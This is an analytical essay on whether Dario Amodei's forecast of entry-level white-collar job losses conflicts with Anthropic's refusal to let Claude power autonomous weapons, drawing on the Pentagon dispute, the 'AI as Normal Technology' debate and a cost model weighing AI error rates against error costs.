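# Can AI take white-collar jobs and still be too unreliable for high-stakes decisions?

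## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text. They can write, answer questions and produce software, and when connected to other tools they can act as "agents" that carry out whole tasks with little direction. Executives, economists and journalists disagree about how these systems will affect white-collar work, which is paid work done mainly with information at a desk or screen, such as law, accounting, software, administration and analysis. A common forecast is that AI will soon do much of this work. Many people also believe that AI makes too many mistakes to be trusted with high-stakes decisions. These are decisions where a single uncaught error causes a large loss that is hard to reverse, such as a diagnosis, a court ruling or the choice of whom a weapon strikes.

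The two views seem inconsistent because a machine that can do a lawyer's job should presumably be dependable enough to make a lawyer's decisions. Dario Amodei, who has publicly stated both views, is the clearest case to start with.

### Amodei's forecast about jobs

Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In May 2025 he told the news outlet Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. Axios' column based on the interview, *Behind the Curtain*, opens with the phrase "wipe out", which is the journalists' wording and not a quotation. But Amodei himself described as quite possible a scenario in which the economy grows 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

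He repeated the figure in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Axios *Behind the Curtain* column on the essay quotes him as writing that "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". He added that AI "more capable than everyone" might arrive in only one to two years. He also wrote that if progress continues at its present exponential rate, which he granted was not certain, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

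The January version covers a later period than the May one. One to five years from May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030, while the same span counted from the January essay runs from January 2027 to January 2031. The January version also uses a weaker verb, because an employer can disrupt a job without abolishing it.

By May 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed again. As Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and talked about jobs changing shape. Once AI does 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands until it fills people's time and makes them ten times as productive. He drew on two older ideas, the Jevons paradox (cheaper work can raise the demand for it) and Amdahl's law (the slowest remaining step limits the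 overall speed). But he also warned that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways. Lichtenberg saw two possible explanations for the shift: Amodei had changed his mind on the evidence, or the gloomier message had become damaging for a company that was suing the Pentagon. An outsider cannot tell which is right. Lichtenberg does not report that Amodei withdrew the 50% figure.

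### The refusal over weapons

The lawsuit arose from Amodei's other claim. On 26 February 2026, he announced that Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude to power fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. On 27 February President Trump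 ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had misapplied one of the statutes. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States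 Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought that the court would probably agree. At the start of December 2026 the petition appears to be still pending, and that designation remains in force. The judges ruled on retaliation, procedure and the secretary's powers, but not on whether Claude could safely pick targets.

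The best evidence of Amodei's view on this question is his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He gave two reasons for refusing, but people usually quote only one, that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons. This is a claim about the errors that current systems make. Amodei offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but he says it did not accept. In private emails that the court later summarised, Anthropic also cited the consequences of errors, saying that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare given how grave a mistake might be.

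Amodei's other reason is that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied upon to exercise the judgment that trained troops exercise every day, and the guardrails they need do not exist yet. This is mostly a different objection from the first, although the phrase "relied upon" makes the two sound alike. A weapon that never misidentified a target would still strike whomever its operator told it to strike, and no soldier in the chain could hesitate or refuse. Supervision and rules might address that problem, but lower error rates would not.

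So only the remark about reliability seems to conflict with the jobs forecast, since the lack of guardrails for weapons doesn't affect whether software can do a bookkeeper's work. Nor was Amodei arguing that AI is bad at things in general. His main objection to mass domestic surveillance, the other use he refused, was more that AI would be alarmingly good at it, able to assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

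### The contradiction as an argument

People who think the two claims conflict rarely spell out why. Their reasoning seems to go like this:

1. An AI can replace a professional only if it is about as reliable as the professional.
2. AI is about to replace professionals in large numbers.
3. AI is not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

If replacement requires professional-level reliability and replacement is close, then professional-level reliability must be close too. This would contradict the statement about high-stakes decisions only if both claims concerned the same date, kind of task, degree of autonomy and standard of reliability. Each of these four conditions is open to doubt, and Amodei's own words give reason to doubt most of them.

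His remark about weapons describes the AI of February 2026, while his forecast covers a period that, on the January count, had not yet begun. The two are compatible, just as a medical student can be unable to operate today and become a surgeon in ten years. But this defence weakens as time passes. If AI is more capable than everyone by January 2028, it should also be reliable enough for weapons at about the same time. If it is still too unreliable then, being more capable than everyone does not include being reliable, and the forecast will need a different defence.

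The tasks differ too. A clerk checking expense claims has written rules and the receipts, and a colleague can repeat the check later. Someone choosing a target works from partial information about people who are trying to hide, so skill at the clerk's task is weak evidence of skill at choosing targets.

The two claims also involve different degrees of autonomy, meaning how far a system's output takes effect without a person approving it. Amodei refused fully autonomous weapons, but he called partially autonomous ones, of the kind now used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He listed with some pride what Claude already did for the Pentagon, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Mistakes in that work can kill people, so he evidently did not object to AI in high-stakes work as long as people made the decisions. Offices mostly use AI in the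 same way, with a person signing off on what the program drafts. The jobs in his forecast are also entry-level, where a senior person already checks the junior's work, so an employer could give that work to AI without giving it the final say.

The remaining assumption, that "reliable enough" means the same thing everywhere, is wrong because the reliability a task requires depends on its error cost, the loss that one uncaught mistake causes, whoever bears it. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100. Over a thousand supplier invoices, it makes about ten mistakes, and the accounts department sends out corrections. Over a thousand military strikes, it hits about ten wrong targets. The same error rate could be acceptable for the invoices but not for the strikes.

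The two claims contradict each other only if all four assumptions hold. Even without a contradiction, either claim could still be false. AI may be too unreliable even for most office work, or the forecast may be wrong for reasons unrelated to reliability. The premise that AI must be as reliable as a professional to replace one is also weaker than it looks, because employers sometimes accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

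### Capability, tasks and exposure

Much of the argument about AI and jobs goes wrong over pairs of words that people use interchangeably.

Capability is what an AI system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, and how bad its failures are. A program that drafts commercial leases might write nine that are better than anything a junior lawyer could write, then omit the tenant's right to end the lease early from the tenth, with no sign that anything is missing. A partner who read the nine and called the program brilliant would be right, and so would a tenant who signed the tenth and called it dangerous. A similar distinction came up at the Pentagon meeting of 24 February, where Hegseth praised what Claude could do and Anthropic worried about how it might fail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,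 Hegseth called those worries "understandable" and did not call the models unsafe. The two sides disagreed much more about who should decide than about the technology.

A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI usually takes over individual tasks rather than the whole job. A paralegal reviews documents, fills in court forms, chases signatures and reassures anxious clients. A program that reviews documents well leaves the other tasks to a person. Applied to a paralegal, Amodei's 90% example means that AI does 36 hours of a 40-hour week, so one person could do the remaining work of ten. The firm might then keep one paralegal, or keep all ten and take on ten times as many cases, depending on how many clients want lawyers at the new price.

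Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid hours because AI does the work. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks in a payroll department. The department's exposure is 80% whether or not anyone loses their job. One company might dismiss half its payroll clerks, while another with the same exposure might keep them all and have them run payroll for other firms. Amodei said at the May 2026 event Lichtenberg covered that "companies have a choice" between doing the same with less and doing more with the same.

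Displacement can also happen without dismissals. In the sequence Axios sketched in 2025, employers first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only afterwards replace existing staff. The column also noted that, according to Anthropic's research, people were then using AI mainly to help with their jobs, though Amodei expected a shift towards AI doing the jobs outright in perhaps a couple of years or less. The word "disrupt" in his January essay could cover anything from a changed routine to a lost salary, so it is a milder forecast than "abolish" would be.

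### White-collar work that is itself high-stakes

Radiologists and judges are white-collar workers who work mainly with information, at a desk, but their mistakes can lead to a patient's death or a defendant's wrongful imprisonment. In these occupations, the two claims can apply to the same decision. For example, it is a contradiction to say both that AI will replace radiologists next year, reading scans with no doctor involved, and that next year's AI will be unfit to read scans without a doctor.

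Amodei's forecast mostly avoids the conflict because it concerns entry-level jobs. The decisions a first-year associate makes when sorting documents are much lower-stakes than a judge's sentencing decisions. His broader prediction, that AI will soon be better than humans at essentially everything, includes high-stakes work, so the reliability of AI in medicine and law matters a great deal to it. The Axios column that carried his jobs warning described the models' readings of medical symptoms as "eerily accurate". To rely on those readings, a hospital would also need to know how often they are wrong, how badly, and whether anyone would notice.

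The boundary between desk work and high-stakes decisions is just as unclear in the military. Much of what Claude did for the Pentagon was desk work, but an unchecked error in an intelligence summary can lead to a strike on the wrong building.

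## The case that one of the claims must be wrong

If an AI has to be about as reliable as a professional to replace one, Amodei's two claims cannot both hold for long, and critics disagree about which one is wrong. Some think AI is still unreliable, so they doubt it will replace most office workers soon. Others think AI is very capable and criticize Amodei's company for calling it unfit for weapons. Most of these critics attack only one claim, so readers usually have to piece together the argument that the two contradict each other.

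### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against the jobs forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy the way those technologies did, over decades and through many human decisions, while remaining a tool that people control.

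*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan from a World Bank conference, divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages and names something that slows each one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and slows when researchers crowd around the same ideas. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that edits code, but products get stuck between an impressive demonstration and a dependable tool. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the product, and users take time to learn. Diffusion is the spread of that use. It may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law, and organisations and laws change most slowly of all. A much better model speeds up only the first stage, so it can arrive without much effect on payrolls.

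Unreliability matters most when developers turn a method into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap" and illustrate it with two systems that learned by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again in harder conditions, but this took more than two decades. Mistakes on public roads can kill people, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last. AI agents that do office work face a milder version of the same problem. Booking the wrong flight does less harm than crashing a car, but no travel company wants its agent to learn by booking thousands of wrong flights.

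Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason for caution is the failure of a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

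This is good evidence about hospitals and courts, but weaker evidence about offices, where no regulator has to approve a program that reconciles accounts. For ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on two other kinds of evidence. One is an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That survey is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence for predictions about 2030.

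The other is the history of electricity, which is more convincing. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan thinks companies hoping for "drop-in replacements" for their staff are repeating the early owners' mistake.

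One weakness of the comparison is that an electric motor needed a new building to be useful, whereas an AI agent can read the same emails and fill in the same forms as the clerk it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what a clerk knows was never written down, so each firm has to teach it to the software separately. That is plausible for a clerk with twenty years in the job but less so for a new graduate, who doesn't know those things either, and Amodei's forecast is about entry-level jobs.

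They do expect work to change a great deal. They think people's jobs will increasingly consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, partly because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. So they think unreliability protects office jobs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they singled out Amodei's "white-collar bloodbath" as unlikely to come true.

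However, they have not taken his side on weapons. Their 2025 essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified systems and needs a separate analysis. Armies may not be slow to adopt AI where mistakes do serious harm. The limits on adoption that the essay describes in medicine come largely from outside regulators, while the Pentagon writes most of its own rules for weapons and was pressing its suppliers for more freedom.

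### Narayanan's 2026 update

In July 2026 Narayanan defended the thesis in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His new evidence included his team's finding that agents' accuracy had risen steeply over about two years while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. An aircraft's autopilot runs alone where the stakes are high, but it does only one job. A language model that drafts diagnoses for a doctor to check is general-purpose and high-stakes, but it doesn't run without a person. Narayanan wasn't discussing weapons, but his rule supports Amodei's refusal, because Claude would need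 all three properties to choose targets by itself.

It also gives a reason to doubt the jobs forecast, though a weaker one, because much entry-level office work is not high-stakes and the rule does not prevent a general-purpose agent from doing such work alone. For that work Narayanan relies on a different argument, which he illustrates with software engineers. Before AI, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and answering for it, and AI is not shrinking those parts.

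If AI instantly did the third of an engineer's work that is coding, the engineer would still need two thirds of the original hours and could produce at most one and a half times as much, not ten times as in Amodei's 90% example. Much of the disagreement about jobs is therefore about what fraction of the work AI can do. That fraction can change, because future models may also decide what to build.

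Narayanan is less consistent about jobs already lost. In 2025 he and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses from AI. In the keynote he said employment of human translators had stayed more or less stable, and used them as an example of a profession that survives automation.

He called the thesis correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. But he said that even if a company achieved this within a year, nobody would be out of work overnight, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a drug invented by a superhuman AI would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

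Clinical trials are an obstacle to curing cancer, but a firm that wants to stop hiring junior analysts faces nothing comparable. Narayanan lists reliability, regulation and unwritten knowledge as obstacles, and all three do slow such a firm down. But a system that can improve itself could presumably make itself more reliable, so self-improvement threatens the thesis more than he acknowledges in the keynote. He and Kapoor were more candid in September 2025. In a footnote in AI as Normal Technology's guide to the essay, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

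### Critics of the normal-technology thesis

The sharpest objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume there will always be something left for people to do. In September 2026 the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, moving people into supervising AI won't save their jobs, because AI can supervise AI too. The post also describes how this could happen. A company pays enough people to record themselves doing a task, then trains the next model on the recordings. Given the progress of recent years, theahura thinks people who say that AI cannot do a task should have to show why.

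Narayanan had answered much the same argument in the keynote two months earlier. He thinks AI alone is competing with people using AI, and that those people can win. He said that tools and learning, rather than biology, limit people in most tasks, so better AI makes people better too. He and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception, since a human partner can now do little more than defer to the machine, but they believe few real-world tasks resemble chess.

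Much of their argument depends on that belief, and they defend it mainly by pointing to predicting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither is much like office work. If checking a tax return turns out to resemble chess, a human partner would add the cost of a salary without improving the result. Narayanan responded to the further suggestion that AI might one day run whole companies by saying that such a world would already be a dystopia and that policy should prevent it. He may be right, but that doesn't show it won't happen.

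Another critic, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances towards superintelligence within a few years. He thinks recursive self-improvement is the central disagreement and that AI is already spreading fast. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures show that a capability can be available without being widely used. But they are old by the standards of this technology, and slow early adoption doesn't prove that later adoption will be slow.

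Some readers accept half of the thesis. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 reply, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI has been slow to affect employment but thought its dangers were far from normal. These views are consistent, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits.

### The argument that people are too slow

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic before the dispute became public, and his case starts from a hypothetical missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December 2025 he asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were on their way to the United States and its models could stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

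Michael gave fuller versions in March 2026. In a podcast interview covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He considered an automatic response low-risk because "it's in space" and the target is a weapon on its way to hit you. In Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash* (2026), he also described hundreds of drones descending on a base at night while the soldiers are asleep. He said no human could fend them off, but an AI-guided laser might.

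In these examples, no careful human is available as an alternative. Suppose a hundred drones attack, and the guards can shoot down five while an automatic laser can shoot down eighty. The laser's twenty misses are no reason to prefer the guards. Waiting to use the laser until it is as dependable as a good officer with an hour to think would get people killed, because no officer will have an hour. Fast Company argues more generally that as weapons get faster, there may eventually be no time for human review, and armies that insist on it may fall behind their rivals.

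This is a good argument for automatic defences, but it shows only that a fairly unreliable machine can be worth using when the alternative is nothing and a wrong shot does little harm, not that AI is reliable. Michael's examples fit that description to different degrees. There are few bystanders near a missile in space, whereas a laser at an airbase could hit a friendly helicopter. The argument doesn't cover the case that worries people most, a machine deciding which person to kill when there is time for a human to decide. Michael seems to accept that risk matters, since he said that the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different risks.

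His examples also may not require a general-purpose model like Claude. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that narrow automated tools usually handle the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as parts of running a nuclear reactor, while people control the overall system. A missile interceptor could be such a tool. Michael would probably reply that better AI helps tell a warhead from a decoy.

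The two sides were closer on this than the public quarrel suggested. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for both the missiles and the drones, and that he turned down the approach because he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need over 20 years. He also said that Anthropic wanted a call each time a new case came up, a claim the company has described as "patently false". He wanted the power to decide, and he never claimed that Claude could safely choose targets. He said of autonomous warfare that "someday it'll be real".

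### The comparison with fallible people

A different reply to Amodei is that he holds AI to the wrong standard. Soldiers misidentify targets and tired doctors misread scans, so a machine needs only to make fewer or less serious mistakes than whatever it replaces. People often use this argument for driverless cars. ChinaTalk applies it to war in the subtitle of *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, asking whether a "warbot" is to an artillery shell what a Waymo driverless taxi is to a human driver. The piece is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. The comparison with a shell is more interesting than the usual one with a soldier, because a shell cannot recognise anything, so a weapon that sometimes recognises a school bus could be an improvement.

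This principle seems right to me only if the comparison covers more than average error rates. A tired gunner's mistakes are limited to one gunner, whereas copies of a program that share a flaw may all make the same mistake on the same day. It also matters whether anyone can foresee the mistakes. In an interview excerpt broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that the AI systems "of today" have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. A commander can plan around a weapon that fails in fog, but not around one that fails for reasons nobody can name in advance. Finally, the comparison needs data. Crashes per mile can be used to compare human drivers with machines, but armies rarely publish how often their soldiers pick the wrong target.

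### The charge of selective ethics

Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, comes closest to attacking the two claims together. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment contradicts Amodei's refusal to allow autonomous targeting. He says a company has no moral authority to lecture the Pentagon if it expects its product to put millions out of work and still sells it as fast as it can. He calls Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous targeting and domestic spying "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He also says that Anthropic agreed in December 2025 to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defence, and that Claude supported the American campaign against Iran.

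Rutter's complaint is about conduct, and Amodei could be a hypocrite and still be right in both predictions. Smoking kills even if the tobacco executive who says so is a hypocrite. Rutter also calls Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons legitimate. His phrase about risk management is less damaging than he intends, because letting AI shoot at missiles while forbidding it to choose human targets is a sensible way to manage risk.

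Michael also alleged a double standard, but about surveillance. He asked why Anthropic could collect data from across the internet when the Pentagon could not. Neither he nor Rutter argued that if AI is good enough to replace office workers, it must be good enough for weapons. That argument would start from Amodei's broader prediction that AI will soon be better than people at essentially everything. Choosing targets is one of the things people do, so if Amodei is right, his objection about reliability will soon stop applying.

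### The reply from dates

Amodei's obvious defence is that his claims are about different times, but this works only until AI surpasses people at everything, which he thought might happen by January 2028. If that forecast and the one about entry-level jobs are both right, AI should become fit for use in weapons at about the time the first jobs are lost, and well before the last ones are.

One way to reconcile the claims is to require AI to be more reliable for weapons than for office work. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes reliable enough for entry-level office work in January 2028 and that its error rate halves every year after that. If weapons require ten times the reliability, AI would reach that standard a little over three years later, in the spring of 2031. If they require a hundred times, it would take more than six and a half years, until 2034. On these assumptions, the jobs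 could disappear years before anyone should trust the weapons. But that gap comes from the difference in standards, not from the dates alone, and Amodei would have to explain why the standards differ so much.

He could also say that capability will keep improving faster than reliability, as Narayanan's measurements suggest it has so far. This would preserve the objection to weapons but somewhat weaken the jobs forecast. Employers would be replacing people with highly capable but unreliable software, so the forecast would hold only for work where errors do little harm or where someone remains to catch them.

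If the problem is that today's models are unreliable, the natural request for Anthropic to make was a ban that ends when the models pass an agreed test. Michael was thinking about the next 20 years, so he had some reason to resist a restriction based on the faults of one year's models. Amodei's offer to work on reliability with the Pentagon points towards such a test, though passing it would not resolve his separate worry about oversight.

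## The case that both hold because errors cost more in some work

Amodei could explain that weapons need a lower error rate than office software because mistakes with weapons do more harm. An employer can apply the same idea by adding the cost of the work to the expected cost of its mistakes, then comparing the total for a person with the total for AI.

### A rule for choosing between a person and AI

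Let w be the cost of having a person do a task once, and a the cost of having AI do it. Let eH be the share of cases the person gets wrong, eA the share the AI gets wrong, and L the error cost. When a person does the task, the average case costs w + eH·L. When AI does it and nobody checks the result, the average case costs a + eA·L. Unchecked AI is therefore cheaper when

a + eA·L < w + eH·L

If the AI makes more mistakes than the person, this is the same as

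L < (w − a) / (eA − eH)

The right-hand side is the break-even error cost, which is the money AI saves on each case divided by the number of extra mistakes it makes per case. If a mistake costs less than that, AI is cheaper overall. If AI costs less than the person and makes no more mistakes, there is no break-even point, and AI is cheaper however much a mistake costs.

The answers can be very different for tasks such as coding an invoice (recording which account a bill belongs to) and deciding whether a patient is well enough to leave hospital. Suppose that in both tasks the person is wrong 2% of the time and the AI 5% of the time. All the figures are illustrative.

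| | Coding an invoice | Discharging a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person (w) | $5 | $100 |
| Cost of AI (a) | $0.10 | $1 |
| Error cost (L) | $20 | $50,000 |
| Total per case with a person | $5.40 | $1,100 |
| Total per case with AI | $1.10 | $2,501 |
| Break-even error cost | about $163 | $3,300 |
| Highest AI error rate at which AI is still cheaper | 26.5% | 2.2% |

The AI is equally unreliable in both jobs, but using it saves $4.30 per invoice and loses $1,401 per patient. An employer could therefore sensibly replace the clerk with the AI but not the doctor.

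The last row shows that an AI can be much less reliable than the person it replaces and still save money if its mistakes cost little. It could be wrong on a quarter of the invoices and cost less than a clerk who is wrong on one in fifty. For the discharge decision, it would have to be almost as reliable as the doctor, because the $99 saved on the doctor's time pays for very few extra mistakes at $50,000 each.

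The two limits differ by a factor of about twelve. If AI's error rate halved every year, as in the weapons example, AI would become good enough for discharge decisions about three and a half years after it became good enough for invoices.

The rule also means that expensive work can be easier to hand over to AI than cheap work. Suppose an analyst's market report costs $2,000, AI can write one for $20, and a mistake in it costs the client $5,000. With the same error rates, the break-even error cost is $66,000, so using AI is clearly worthwhile. It isn't worthwhile for a $5 data-entry task whose mistakes cost $200. The rule depends on the size of the loss compared with the wage, and plenty of well-paid office work consists of producing documents whose mistakes cost little compared with the hours spent on them.

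Zellinger and Thomson (2025) propose a similar rule for choosing between AI models in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They add up the cost of running a model, the cost of waiting for its answer and the "price of error", the sum an organisation would accept as fair compensation for one mistake. They suggest that this price is more than $100 for a model that takes medical notes and perhaps $1 for one that searches an online shop. In their tests on difficult mathematics questions, the more expensive "reasoning" models were worth their price if a mistake cost more than one cent and speed did not matter. A company therefore has little reason to economise on the model for most office tasks.

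Zellinger and Thomson's estimate of the price of a wrong medical diagnosis shows how much depends on L. They start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and assume that doctors face one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. Only one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so their formula gives a price of $333 per error, although they put it at about $1,000. With $333 in place of $50,000, the AI in the discharge example costs about $18 per patient and the doctor about $107. A hospital that counted only lawsuits would give the decision to the AI. The doctor is cheaper only if the calculation includes what the patient loses, and employers do not always count losses that fall on others.

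### What an average error cost leaves out

The rule counts every mistake in a task as equally bad. In practice L is an average, and tasks with the same average can differ greatly in how bad their worst mistakes are.

The cost of an error depends partly on whether anyone notices it. A supplier who receives too little money will report it, but one who receives too much may not. Suppose a miscoded invoice costs $20 to correct if someone spots it within a month and $400 if the auditors find it at the end of the year. If more than about 38% of the mistakes go unnoticed until the audit, the average error costs more than $163 and the clerk becomes cheaper than the AI, even though neither's accuracy has changed.

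AI's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a person's. A clerk who does not understand an invoice may leave the field blank or ask a colleague, whereas a language model may fill in a plausible wrong code. The rule assumes both kinds of mistake cost the same. If the clerk's mistakes cost $20 each, the AI stops being cheaper when its mistakes cost about $106 each. An employer therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes each makes, as well as how many.

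Kinds of work also differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake. The best evidence comes from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. This fits the idea that people mostly give agents work where mistakes do little lasting harm.

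However, nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions, so the sample is weak evidence about unchecked AI. An agent may also take hundreds of actions to finish one task. If a task took 100 actions and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true share is likely to be lower. Anthropic warned that its averages could hide riskier uses.

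Mistakes can also come all at once. Suppose the AI codes 10,000 invoices a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, the department deals with about 500 of them every day, at a cost of $10,000. But if the AI codes every invoice correctly for nineteen days, then misreads a new invoice format and gets all 10,000 wrong on the twentieth, the average error rate is the same and the department loses $200,000 in one day. Somebody is likely to notice 10,000 wrong invoices, and a single repair may fix them all. A discharge rule that went wrong in the same way could send hundreds of patients home before anyone noticed. The insurer Chubb warns its customers about the same problem, saying that "errors replicate across transactions".

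Using several different models protects against errors less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old, but Kim and colleagues' result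 gives no reason to expect better models to differ more.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have missed every interview. When each employer picked one of the models at random, about 20% did. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of these rejections were errors. But if the models undervalue someone for a bad reason, applying elsewhere may not help, which harms that person much more than a single rejection would.

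A company can easily miss rare disasters when it estimates the average cost of an error. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 invoice mistakes cost $10, and the remaining one sends $5 million to a fraudster. The average error then costs about $510, well above the break-even of $163. But a company that examined its first hundred mistakes would have a 99% chance of finding only $10 ones, and it would then conclude that AI saves money.

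The cost of AI errors already varies this much in real cases. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, a ruling forced Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. In another case, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million, alleging that an AI-written search summary had spread false statements about it. Both programs were answering questions, but the first mistake cost an airline a discount and the second may cost much more, although the $110 million is only what the plaintiff is seeking.

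Insurers estimate what errors will cost, and many are reluctant to do this for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Insurers do not know how often AI causes losses or how large the losses can be, and they cannot see how their customers use it. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a single failure.

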